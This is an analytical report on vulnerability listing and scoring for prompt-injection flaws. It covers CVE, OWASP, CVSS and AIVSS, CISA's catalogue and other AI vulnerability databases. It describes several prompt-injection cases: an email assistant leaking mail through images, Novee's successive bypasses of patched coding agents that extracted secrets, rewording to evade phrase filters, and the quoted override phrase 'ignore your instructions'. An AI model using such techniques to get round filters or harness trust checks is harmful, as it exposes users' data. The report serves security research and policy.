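Scanners mainly affect customers. A scanner can prompt a customer to install an update only after the vendor has released one, and it has nothing to check in a hosted product such as the email assistant. It may put some pressure on the vendor, since customers tend to complain about a product that keeps appearing in scan reports without a fix.

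A buyer can write either kind of listing into a contract. It could require a supplier to fix every CVE scored 9.0 or higher within 30 days. A supplier that is its own CNA would then have some control over what it must fix, because it decides whether to assign the identifier and often provides the score. The buyer could instead require tests against OWASP's ten categories before each release, but a supplier could meet that requirement with weak tests.

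A shared name for a type of flaw can help a report reach the right people. OWASP's entry on leaked prompts gave Open WebUI's developers a reason to treat their two permission flaws as security issues, though they might have fixed them anyway. A shared name can also lead people to overlook differences between flaws, as when bounty programmes close separate prompt injection reports as duplicates.

### Does publicity speed up patches?

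Listings probably do change how vendors fix flaws in ordinary software. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used data from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of flaws. It estimated that disclosing a flaw raised the chance that a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch would do so at a given moment by nearly two and a half times.

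In a hypothetical example, a vendor with a 2% chance of releasing the patch on any given day has a 50% chance of having released it after about 34 days. If the daily chance is 5%, this takes about 14 days.

Arora and colleagues also found that open-source vendors responded faster than others, and that vendors responded faster to severe flaws and to flaws that CERT had disclosed. The CERT result comes closest to showing an effect of listing, since it suggests that vendors respond faster to a notice from a well-known body than to a post elsewhere. But CERT may have chosen to disclose the flaws that vendors would have considered urgent anyway.

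The data date from 2001–2003, before most vendors had bounty programmes, according to The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that replotted them. And the study measures publicity, which doesn't require a CVE identifier. A researcher's blog post about the email assistant's image trick would embarrass the company about as much with or without a CVE identifier.

A second problem with applying the result to language models is that a quick fix may not be effective. For ordinary software, a patch usually fixes the flaw, so the number of days until its release is a reasonable measure of success. But a company under pressure over a prompt injection could release a phrase filter the next morning, and a study that counted days would record an excellent response even though a reworded email might still get the injection past the filter.

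In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a group of large US companies had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these companies with technology firms in China and Russia, which Anthropic's terms excluded. The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures, publishing about 36 more vulnerabilities per company each month, but took no longer than before to fix reported flaws.

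This suggests that large vendors can list many more flaws without falling behind on repairs. It doesn't show that listing makes them fix flaws faster, because access to the model changed how many flaws they found and may also have helped them write patches. Mosk also points out that a vendor's fix doesn't show whether or when users installed it.

Mosk found that the share of these companies' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, and found no sign that attackers had exploited the additional ones. These findings ease the common worry that publishing more flaws helps criminals when the flaws are ordinary bugs with a working patch, but they are less reassuring about prompt injections, because other people may be able to reword a published attack until it gets past the filter.

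### Deadlines that depend on a CVE identifier

The US government's main tool for speeding up repairs is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have already used. According to Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?*, a flaw must have a CVE identifier and an available remediation to be included. The catalogue can therefore get customers to apply an existing fix, but it can't do much to make a vendor produce the first one.

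The security ratings company Bitsight found that organisations fix listed flaws faster, taking a median of 174 days compared with 621 days for unlisted flaws. Its sample covered 1.4 million organisations, according to The Register, and most of them had no legal duty to meet CISA's deadlines. More than 60% of the fixes still came after the deadline.

The gap of about 3.6 times probably overstates the catalogue's effect, because flaws that attackers are using also get news coverage and urgent vendor notices. And every listed flaw has a remediation, while some unlisted flaws may have none, which would lengthen their median regardless of what CISA did.

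Bitsight's comparison by severity, quoted in Dark Reading, found that organisations fixed critical flaws 2.6 times faster if the flaws were in the catalogue, but there was almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. If inclusion alone made organisations act, they should have fixed the medium-severity flaws faster too. Listing seems to matter most when the severity score already gives organisations a reason to hurry, so it may do little for prompt-level flaws with modest scores, such as the leaked REMS prompt.

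The catalogue has not kept pace with attackers either. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys found in four years of data on listed flaws that the share of critical ones still open after seven days rose from 56% to 63%, while security teams closed 6.5 times as many tickets. Qualys sells tools for managing such flaws, and Abbasi argues that organisations should change how they manage them, but his figures fit Bitsight's finding that most organisations miss the deadlines.

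In June, CISA tied deadlines even more closely to CVE identifiers. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive, civilian federal agencies must decide how quickly to install an update by asking four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw, identified by its CVE number, in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

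CISA publishes its own answers to the last three for every CVE identifier. A prompt injection without an identifier can't be in the catalogue, and agencies would have to work out the other answers themselves.

The first question is a poor fit for prompt injection. An email assistant may run on a machine that nobody can reach from the internet, yet any stranger can send text to its model by email. An agency that checked only whether the machine was exposed would underestimate the risk.

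These rules also affect hosted services. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, will require providers to follow matching rules from 7 December 2026. Providers that need more time can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. Under the rules, providers must remediate flaws in CISA's catalogue on CISA's timetable unless they have a valid technical reason not to. Agencies using services without the certification have to deal with the provider directly, according to Red Sky Alliance.

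A company that sells the email assistant to federal agencies would therefore risk losing customers if it ignored a catalogued flaw. However, FedRAMP lets a provider mitigate a flaw until attackers can no longer exploit it automatically or reach it from the internet, instead of removing it completely. The company might claim that a phrase filter does this, but a buyer should be sceptical, because an attacker can also automate the rewording that gets past the filter.

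The catalogue has probably had little influence on prompt-level flaws so far, because it contains none of the CWE-1427 records on vuln.today's list. It could still include prompt injections under other CWE numbers.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products to the authorities, whether or not it has a CVE identifier. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The Act defines a vulnerability to include a weakness or susceptibility as well as a flaw, so a manufacturer would find it hard to avoid reporting a damaging prompt injection by calling it a weakness. But the duty covers only products with digital elements, including the remote processing they depend on, so a purely web-based assistant may fall outside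 it.

### What the older OWASP list suggests

OWASP's list for web applications has had much longer to influence developers. It has included injection since its first edition in 2003, about seven years before the peak in SQL injection attacks that David C describes.

The list may still have helped by persuading makers of developer tools to adopt the safer defaults that later made SQL injection rare. Without the list, the peak might have been higher or later. Simply comparing years can't show whether it helped, because scanners, programming languages and the kinds of websites people built also changed. OWASP's 2017 figures on the share of tested applications with each flaw could help show whether a flaw became rarer, but not why.

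The history of SQL injection suggests that a warning has more effect when it comes with a remedy developers can adopt once. Parameterised queries were such a remedy, whereas OWASP's main advice on prompt injection, to limit what a model can do, requires new decisions for every product. Training may therefore matter more than it did for SQL injection, because no default setting will make those decisions for an untrained developer.

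Many applications in Yang and colleagues' sample relied on an instruction to keep the prompt hidden, which suggests that OWASP's advice hasn't reached everyone. But some developers may have written their prompts before the warning, and others may have added the instruction as a harmless extra.

### What counts as a fix

A vendor that announces a fix for a prompt injection may have done anything from adding a phrase to a filter to rebuilding the product. These changes differ in how well they work and whether a customer can confirm them.

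| Change | Example in the email assistant | Can a version number identify it? | How a customer could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked phrase | A filter rejects emails that contain "ignore your instructions" | Yes | Repeat the known attack, then reword it |
| Retraining | A new model follows planted text less often | Only if the vendor identifies the model's version | Try many attacks and measure how often they work |
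| Removed permission | The window no longer loads outside images | Yes | Ask for an outside image and see whether it loads |
| Approval step | The user must confirm every outgoing message | Yes, if the step is always on | Try to send a message without confirming it |
| Redesign | The model reads each sender's mail in a separate request | Partly, since customers may also have to change settings | Review the design and the settings |

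These answers apply when the customer has an installed copy. Customers of a hosted service usually can't see a version number, so they have to rely on the vendor's announcement or, if the vendor allows it, run their own tests.

The easiest change for a vendor to make is to block the phrase used in the reported attack. It is also the easiest to mistake for a full fix, because the original attack stops working and the researcher who reported it may confirm this in good faith. Thacker compares repeatedly changing the system prompt to whack-a-mole, and recommends changing the application's architecture where possible.

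Retraining can help against many attacks at once, but a customer needs a lot of tests to see the benefit. Even if 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could be about 3%, because an attack with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). The result may also change when the vendor replaces the model, so a customer who tested the assistant in March knows little about its behaviour in June unless the vendor says which model it uses.

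Removing a permission suits a CVE record better than any other change. A chat window either loads outside images or doesn't, so the vendor can name the first safe version and a customer can confirm it with a simple test. Strictly speaking, removing the permission is remediation, at least for that route, whereas blocking a phrase or retraining a model is mitigation.

An approval step falls in between. It works only if the model can't turn it off, as it could in the first Strands flaw, and if users read what they approve. Someone who confirms 50 harmless messages a day may not notice the one addressed to a stranger.

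A CVE record can list a fixed version whether the vendor blocked a phrase or removed a dangerous permission. The vendor may describe the change but doesn't have to, so a customer who sees only "fixed in version 4.2" can't tell which the vendor did.

### The Novee reports on three coding agents

In late July and August 2026, Novee Security, which uses AI agents to test software for flaws, published attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. These coding agents can run automatically when an outsider submits a bug report or a proposed change to a software project. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee, attacked the vendors' own projects in the configurations that the vendors ship by default.

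Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged found three flaws in Anthropic's agent in succession, each after Anthropic had patched the previous one. Anthropic already ran 23 checks for dangerous commands. It then removed the agent's access to the command line, but Meged still extracted secrets through actions that the agent approved automatically.

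Meged told Help Net Security that each patch had closed the specific hole and that the patches weren't lazy. But each also showed where Anthropic now drew the line between safe and unsafe actions, and so where to look next. In Meged's view, prompt injection was only the delivery mechanism, and the vulnerabilities were in the harness's logic for determining what to trust. This agrees with Thacker's argument.

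The three vendors' responses left customers with very different information.

| Product | What the vendor did | First fixed version | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Released several patches | 2.1.163, for the last flaw | 6.5 |
| Gemini CLI | Changed which folders and commands the agent trusts | 0.39.1 | 10.0 |
| Codex | Split its own project's workflow into isolated jobs and documented the risk | None | None reported |

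GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes the last Claude Code flaw and tells customers who update by hand to install the new version. Customers with automatic updates had already received the fix. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports several patches from Anthropic but only this one identifier.

Google's advisory came out in April, before Novee went public. The GitHub Advisory Database's copy, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security and lists two problems. When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, it automatically trusted the settings in the folder it was working in. In one mode it also ignored the user's detailed list of permitted commands, so a prompt injection could lead it to run others.

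Google changed both behaviours, knowing that this would break some customers' workflows, so installing version 0.39.1 doesn't complete the repair. Google tells users to check whether each automated workflow handles text from outsiders. They can declare the folder trusted if it doesn't, but should harden the workflow first if it does. A hurried customer could restore the old behaviour by declaring the folder trusted without hardening the workflow, and a scanner that checks only the version would report no problem.

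OpenAI's response gave scanners even less to detect. ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* (2026) reports that the remedy for Codex is a workflow change, with no product update. Underhill adds that other organisations with similar multi-stage workflows may still be vulnerable. These organisations would have to learn about the problem from OpenAI's documentation or the news.

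The difference between Anthropic's score of 6.5 and Google's 10.0 mostly reflects how each vendor divided its problems into records, so it doesn't show that Google's agent was much more dangerous overall. Anthropic's record covers only the last of the three flaws, which could leak data. Google's covers attacks that could run commands, which also threaten the system's integrity and availability. Witts reports that the first Claude Code flaw let Meged run commands too.

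The CWE numbers don't connect the cases either. GitLab files the Claude Code flaw under three weaknesses, and GitHub files the Gemini CLI flaw under four. The two lists share only the general category for exposing sensitive information. Neither includes CWE-1427, the number for prompt injection, so a search by that number would miss both flaws.

### Can paying for each finding hide a design problem?

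Anthropic paid Meged a bounty in every round. Meged considers this fair and doesn't accuse the company of bad faith, but thinks it can send the wrong signal. A bounty programme pays for one bug at a time, so if the same researcher keeps breaking the same part of the design in different ways, each payment suggests that the matter is closed while the underlying exposure remains. Meged prefers Google's approach because Google called its change an update to the trust model, which identified the problem as one of design.

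The criticism fairly describes what can happen, but paying for each finding doesn't seem to be the cause. The GitHub copy of the advisory shows that Google also received the Gemini CLI reports through its bounty programme, and Google still changed the design. Anthropic's payments may also be why it learned of the second and third flaws from a researcher rather than through a theft. A vendor could keep paying for each bug and add a rule that a third report against the same component triggers a design review.

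The CVE counting rules have a similar weakness, because they turn a series of reports about one bad design into separate records, each with a fixed version. Every record is accurate, but the latest can mislead someone who reads it alone. A CNA could reduce the problem by linking each record to the earlier ones.

Meged proposes that the harness check trust again when a later component uses something, instead of relying on an earlier decision. For example, a command that only reads a file may be safe by itself, but not if another component then publishes the output. Meged found versions of this mistake at all three companies, which suggests that developers of such agents share an assumption. Novee has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the vendors' changes support it, since Google and OpenAI both altered what a later step may trust.

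### Did the identifiers cause the fixes?

Listings seem unlikely to have changed how vendors fixed the flaws in the Novee case. PolicyLayer's *Gemini CLI* notes that the flaw had no CVE identifier when Google published its advisory and the fix. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* now lists it as CVE-2026-12537, so the identifier came later. Anthropic had also already sent its fix to customers with automatic updates when the advisory for CVE-2026-54316 appeared. The vendors may have hurried because they expected Novee to publish, but that pressure would have come from the researcher rather than the listings.

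In an earlier case involving coding agents, a researcher named Guan reported prompt injection flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot agent, according to VibeCodeHQ, a site about AI coding tools. Anthropic and GitHub paid bounties, though GitHub had first dismissed the report, and Google resolved its issue by November 2025. None of the three assigned a CVE identifier or published an advisory, so scanners would not have warned customers who had locked their copy to an old version.

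The Gemini calendar flaw seems to fit the same pattern. Listing a flaw also doesn't guarantee a fix, since several records from outside CNAs, including EmailGPT's, list no fixed version. But these CNAs may deal mostly with vendors that don't respond, so the records are weak evidence that an identifier has no effect.

The cases suggest that large vendors with active security teams respond mainly to the report, and that an identifier is more useful to their customers than to the vendors themselves. An identifier could matter more for small vendors, because a flaw in a little-known program might otherwise get no attention. But none of these cases or studies isolates the effect of a CVE identifier or an OWASP entry on how vendors fix prompt-level flaws.

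### How to isolate the effect

A CNA could test the effect of identifiers by randomising the order in which it works through old disclosures. VulnCheck, for example, could list publicly disclosed prompt injections in installable software that have no identifier, assign identifiers to a random half immediately, and leave the rest for six months. Every flaw would already be public, so any difference between the groups would come from the listing. The delay would be easier to justify if VulnCheck couldn't process them all at once anyway. If someone requested an identifier for a delayed flaw, VulnCheck should assign it as usual, but researchers should still count the flaw in its original group.

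After six months, testers who didn't know which flaws had identifiers would try the original attack and 20 rewordings of it on the latest version of each product. Including the rewordings would prevent a phrase filter from being counted as a complete fix. For open-source packages, download figures for each version could also roughly show whether customers had updated.

The main obstacle is finding enough flaws. If 40% of unlisted flaws get a working fix within six months and an identifier raises this to 55%, the study would need 150 flaws in each group to have about a 75% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With 40 in each group, the chance would be about 27%. CIRCL's whole list of CWE-1427 records is shorter than that, so several CNAs would probably have to take part.

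Testing an OWASP entry requires a different experiment, because the entry should affect a product before its release. Researchers could ask 60 teams of developers to build an email assistant, give half of them OWASP's 2026 entries and the other half a general security guide of the same length, and send every finished assistant the same malicious emails. They would count the ways each assistant leaked private mail and record whether the team had blocked phrases or restricted the assistant's permissions. This would measure what the entries teach people who read them. Measuring whether the list changes products on the market would require a large company to train its own teams on the list in random order and compare the flaws that testers find in their next releases.

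## What does listing more flaws cost, and what other records could hold them?

Nobody has shown that a CVE identifier or an OWASP entry makes vendors fix prompt-level flaws sooner, so the case for listing more of them depends partly on how much work each listing creates. Someone has to check each report, write the record and score it, and then every company that uses the product has to decide whether to act on it. All of that work is wasted if the record is wrong.

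### A record for every successful prompt

Suppose a researcher finds 50 wordings that make the email assistant leak mail through an image. A database that counted successful prompts would have 50 entries for one flaw, a window that loads images, and a 51st wording would make it incomplete. The CVE counting rules avoid this by counting what a vendor can fix separately. But vendors often ask researchers to report each successful injection privately, which can produce the same near-duplicates.

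In April 2025, Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury argued against this practice in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*. He writes that private disclosure makes sense when a vendor can fix the flaw, but that no vendor can fix prompt injection. Blocking one prompt does little because another that works usually turns up, often the same day. Calling the first one fixed makes things worse because defenders relax, even though an attacker who takes control of the agent can still do anything it can do for its user.

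Bargury would treat injections more like malware. Operating systems such as Windows will run malicious programs, and nobody reports each new one to Microsoft as a vulnerability. Researchers instead publish the program's hash, a short code computed from the file that lets others recognise a copy. Bargury wants researchers to share successful injections just as openly, to demonstrate the risk a vendor chose when it designed the agent. Researchers would still privately disclose mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a vendor may have made unknowingly.

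The comparison with malware has a weakness. A hash helps defenders recognise a malicious file without giving anyone the file, but a researcher who wants to demonstrate an injection to customers has to publish the prompt, which anyone could then paste into an email. This would be dangerous while the assistant's window still loaded outside images and fairly harmless once it stopped, so the timing of publication matters more than Bargury acknowledges.

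The argument is much stronger as a rule for what to count. Under that rule, the window that loads any image would get one report and sending messages without approval would get another, but the 50 wordings would get none. The CVE rules already recommend something close to this. Bargury's company benefits from striking demonstrations, but that doesn't weaken the point about counting.

### The workload in 2026

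New prompt injection records would go into a system that is already struggling. At the CVE Program's forum on 30 July 2026, some participants said they were getting at least ten times as many reports as before because of AI tools that search software for flaws. Many of these reports were duplicates or false alarms, and the false alarms had become harder to spot because they looked professional. Participants also described large backlogs and burnout.

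Researchers generally said automation had helped them, but open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, said it had hardly reduced their manual work. The organisers treated the survey as a trial run. People with a backlog probably had more reason to attend, so the answers are better evidence of what the problems are than of how common they are.

According to the NVD, NIST staff added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. In April 2026, NIST narrowed its priorities and stopped scheduling work on backlogged records that the NVD had published before March. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes NIST computer scientist Harold Booth as saying "our ability to keep up is just not there".

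Prompt injections account for very little of this strain. CIRCL's list had 29 records under CWE-1427 in November, whereas the CVE Program had published more than 67,000 records in 2026 by mid-September. Even if there were ten times as many prompt injection records, they would make up less than half of one percent of that total. The workload is therefore a weak reason to refuse a record for each separately fixable flaw, though it is a good reason not to list every wording of an attack. A prompt injection may still take a CNA longer to process than an ordinary bug, because the CNA has to decide whether the result counts as harm.

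### Are more names a sign of more risk?

Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security told the forum that people shouldn't panic about the growing list. Gamblin sees CVE as a naming system, which has more names partly because more organisations are looking for flaws and recording them. Only a small fraction of those flaws require urgent action. Gamblin would rather count the flaws that attackers exploit and the flaws that vendors and customers fix.

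The growth has been faster than even Gamblin expected. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), Gamblin forecast in April that the CVE Program would add 70,135 records in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. At the pace it had reached by September, the programme would have passed that figure in the autumn. The faster growth doesn't refute the argument, which is about danger rather than volume, because most of the flaws were in the software before anyone identified them.

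The number of records also depends on what people choose to record. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) reports that Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser with Anthropic's Mythos model, but only three warranted CVEs. If Mozilla had requested 271 identifiers, the list would have grown much more, but the browser would have been no more dangerous.

Gamblin is right about risk, but each new identifier still creates work. A scanner may open a ticket for every match, and a contract may set a deadline for fixing every high-scoring flaw. Ray Carney of Tenable pointed out at the forum that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists but doesn't establish whether an organisation should deal with it first. A security team that acts on every identifier will have more work as the number grows, even if the risk stays the same.

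Chris Nims of the bank Capital One favours fixing flaws quickly with the help of AI and spending less time debating whether they are exploitable, because the debate can take engineers longer than the fix. This would work for the email assistant's image trick but not for the false summary, which has no quick fix.

### Records of flaws that did not exist

In late July 2026 a new GitHub account published dozens of security advisories, many of them about SQLite, a database engine built into many programs. Several already had CVE identifiers, and the NVD and CISA had rated some of them critical. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slops* (Berger, 2026) describes how the security company JFrog checked six of the SQLite advisories in detail.

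JFrog compared each advisory with SQLite's source code, then ran the example attacks on the official releases. One advisory attributed the flaw to a function that did not yet exist in the affected version. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that had only 2,706 lines. None of the six attacks caused a crash. In a broader audit of 55 advisories from the account, JFrog concluded that 54 were fabricated and one described a real bug.

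JFrog believes an AI wrote the advisories, mainly because an AI-text detector flagged them. Such detectors make mistakes, so this conclusion is less certain than the finding that the six flaws didn't exist.

The false records quickly made work for other people. Red Hat, which sells a version of the Linux operating system, gave one of the flaws the maximum score of 10.0, then lowered it to 7.6 a day later. Nair (2026) opened a Red Hat tracking ticket for another on the morning of 28 July. Less than five hours later, Petr Khartskhaev closed it and called the report "completely bogus". A poster on the SQLite User Forum (2026) complained that MITRE would accept a CVE from anyone without validation but demanded validation before removing one.

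According to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, MITRE seems to have rejected the whole batch on 30 July, the day JFrog published its analysis and the CVE Program held its forum. The correction took only days, but that may not be typical, because SQLite is famous software with public code and attentive developers. If MITRE did reject everything, it may also have removed the record of the one real bug.

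False reports of prompt injection would be harder to disprove. Anyone can check whether a function or a line of code exists, but a report that a certain email makes an assistant leak mail may not cite any code. Failing to reproduce the attack doesn't prove the report false, because an attack that works one time in 20 will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time.

A CNA could ask for better evidence before assigning an identifier. At a minimum, the vulnerability report should include the date, the model version if known, the assistant's settings, the number of attempts and the number of successes. A recording of the harness sending data out would be more convincing than a screenshot of the model's answer, since the answer can describe an email that was never sent.

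### Why one severity score fits badly

A single CVSS score works well when an attack has the same result in every installation. Prompt injection often doesn't, because a model may ignore a planted instruction on one attempt and follow it on the next. CVSS rates attack complexity as low or high and has no field for a success rate. An assessor could rate an attack that works 2% of the time as high complexity because it usually fails, or as low complexity because the attacker can just resend it.

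The damage also depends on what the company has connected to the model. The table shows CVSS 4.0 scores for the email assistant in two configurations. For both, the assessor assumes that the stranger attacks over the internet without an account, that the attack takes some skill, and that the user actively takes part by requesting a summary.

| | Reads only public newsletters | Reads the whole mailbox and sends messages without approval |
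|---|---|---|
| What the stranger achieves | A false summary and a minor privacy loss | Stolen mail and messages sent in the user's name |
| Damage to confidentiality | Low | High |
| Damage to integrity | Low | High |
| Damage to availability and to other systems | None | None |
| CVSS score | 2.1 (low) | 7.4 (high) |

OWASP gives the same scores to two other attacks with exactly these ratings. An assessor who counted asking for a summary as passive participation might get slightly higher scores for both.

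The model and the planted passage could be the same in both configurations. If both are settings of one product, no single score suits all the company's customers. A score of 7.4 would alarm people who use the assistant only for gardening newsletters, while a score of 2.1 would mislead a law firm. CVSS lets customers adjust a score to their own circumstances, but they can do this sensibly only if the record explains which settings matter.

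At the July forum, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that language models may exaggerate a flaw's severity when simply asked for a score. They may do better if they have to rate each CVSS attribute against its definition. A CNA that receives an AI-written report with a score of 9.8 should therefore rate each attribute itself.

### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP has proposed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), an addition to CVSS for AI agents. Huang (2026) announced the current draft in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS was still at version 0.8 in mid-2026, according to the security company Spektion (2026).

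AIVSS starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and adds an amount that depends on what the agent can do:

`uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factors ÷ 10) × threat`

`AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation`

The assessor rates ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds up the ratings. The threat value is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation value is 1 for weak or missing protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

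The next table rates the two configurations on each of the ten factors. The ratings follow one reasonable reading of OWASP's definitions, and another assessor might choose different ones.

| Factor | Newsletters only | Whole mailbox, can send |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without human approval | 0 | 1 |
| Range and power of its tools | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural language controls what it does | 0.5 | 1 |
| Uses its surroundings to decide on actions | 0 | 0.5 |
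| Behaviour varies for the same input | 1 | 1 |
| Its decisions are hard to trace | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Memory, changing identity, other agents, self-modification | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 4.5 |

With a working demonstration and no protection, the newsletter version's uplift is 7.9 × 0.20 × 0.97 ≈ 1.5, raising its score from 2.1 to 3.6. The mailbox version's uplift is 2.6 × 0.45 × 0.97 ≈ 1.1, raising its score from 7.4 to 8.5. Both versions stay in their CVSS severity bands, so a team that sorted its work by band would not change its priorities.

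The score changes much more in OWASP's own example of prompt injection, in which an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate results. The assistant has no relevant tools, but OWASP gives it the highest rating for memory, variable behaviour and several other factors, which raises the score from 2.1 (low) to 7.1 (high). OWASP advises a company with such an assistant to limit its autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the technical flaw alone would barely reduce the risk.

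That advice is sensible and close to Thacker's, but the score is hard to defend. The damage is still inaccurate results, yet the score is now almost as high as the mailbox assistant's CVSS score for stolen mail. This happens because the formula adds part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so scores for the mildest flaws can rise the most.

The same effect makes priorities harder to set. Under CVSS, three of OWASP's ten worked examples are critical, three are high, three are medium and one is low. Under AIVSS, seven are critical and three are high. OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so seven of the ten would tie for first priority, which is too many for a team that already has more tickets than it can handle.

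AIVSS also counts some things twice. An agent's access to other systems can raise the CVSS damage ratings, then raise the total again through the tools factor. AIVSS also doesn't account for how often an attack succeeds, since variable behaviour adds the same amount whether the attack works 1% or 90% of the time.

Strong protection can lower a score by at most a third, because OWASP doubts that any protection can remove all of an agent's risk. The mailbox assistant's score would fall from 8.5 to 5.7. If the company blocked outside images and removed the assistant's ability to send mail, an assessor should recalculate the CVSS score instead of relying on this reduction. OWASP calls the limit provisional and plans to revise it as organisations report results.

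Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes another draft, a rating system for jailbreaks from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The system rates a jailbreak by how much it improves on existing cyberattack tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, and how easily someone could discover and use it. A stranger who steals a mailbox through the email assistant may gain no new ability to build cyberattacks, so the theft could get the lowest rating for capability. The forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the system before then.

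### Other places to record a flaw

A flaw that doesn't suit the CVE list could go into a different database. The security company Palo Alto Networks argues in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) that threats to AI fall outside the CVE Program's traditional scope. Its best examples are harmful files, such as a model with a hidden backdoor or a poisoned dataset. A company may need to know that such a file is malicious even if no product has a flaw. The argument is much weaker for prompt injection, because the CVE rules allow identifiers for such flaws and CNAs have already assigned dozens.

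The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by a non-profit, is the nearest equivalent of the CVE list. It records a vulnerability, meaning a way an AI system can fail, separately from reports of that failure happening. This would suit the 50 wordings better than CVE does, because one entry for the email assistant's image trick could have 50 reports attached. AVID also covers failures such as bias, so it could include a false summary without anyone having to decide whether the summary breached security.

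MITRE's ATLAS lists prompt injection and system prompt extraction as techniques and includes case studies of attacks and demonstrations. An administrator can't use it to check whether a particular version of the email assistant is safe.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), through which operators of critical infrastructure would exchange warnings. In January 2026, Palo Alto Networks still described the centre as yet to be established. The centre could warn a hospital about an attack before the vendor had a fix, but if it shared warnings only with members, small companies that use an email assistant might never see them.

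The Cloud Security Alliance has planned a CNA for AI agents. The new CNA would have specialist knowledge, and its entries would be ordinary CVE records. A vendor that is already a CNA would normally still decide first whether a flaw in its products gets a CVE identifier, so the new CNA would help most with products whose makers aren't CNAs.

Two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2024 would have changed the existing databases. The Senate's Secure Artificial Intelligence Act would have required NIST and CISA to adapt the NVD and the CVE Program to AI vulnerabilities, and would have created a public database of AI incidents. The House's AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would have required NIST to add AI vulnerabilities to the NVD. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

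| Record | What one entry describes | Who may submit | Must the vendor respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE list | One flaw in a product | Anyone may ask; a CNA decides | Not with a fix, but it can lose the decision on a public flaw if it ignores a request |
| AVID | A type of failure in an AI system, or one report of it | Anyone, subject to review | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | An attack technique or a case study | Anyone may propose an entry; MITRE decides | No |
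| AI-ISAC, as recommended | A threat or a known AI vulnerability | Not settled in the plan; probably members and government | Not settled in the plan |
| Cloud Security Alliance's planned CNA | One flaw in an AI agent | Anyone may ask; the CNA decides | As for the CVE list |
| The 2024 bills | An AI vulnerability or incident | Anyone, through voluntary reports | No |

None of these would force a vendor to fix anything, so moving prompt injections out of the CVE list would not give researchers a stronger remedy. It would also put customers at a disadvantage, because their scanners already use CVE identifiers. AVID and ATLAS are therefore more useful as additions to the CVE list than as replacements. A CVE record could cover the window that loads outside images, and an AVID entry could collect the wordings and the false summaries.

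NIST can't keep up with the records it already has. If a new law like the one proposed in 2024 required it to cover AI vulnerabilities without giving it more staff, the result would probably be more entries marked "lowest priority".

### A pilot for flaws that AI finds in other software

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which is easy to confuse with these proposals, would let companies that build the most advanced AI models assign identifiers to vulnerabilities that their AI discovers in other organisations' software. If Anthropic's model found a memory error in a video player, for example, Anthropic might be able to assign the identifier. The pilot would not change who assigns identifiers to prompt injections in Claude.

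Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said in April that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The pilot is meant to last six months, after which the programme will review the results and decide whether to continue it.

Its conditions are stricter than those for ordinary CNAs. An AI company must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, and link to the product's code or download page. It may not assign an identifier if the product's maker is itself a CNA. Otherwise, it must contact the maker and wait 72 hours in case the maker wants a different CNA to publish the record. It should also propose a fix where feasible, unless the maker has said it doesn't want such proposals.

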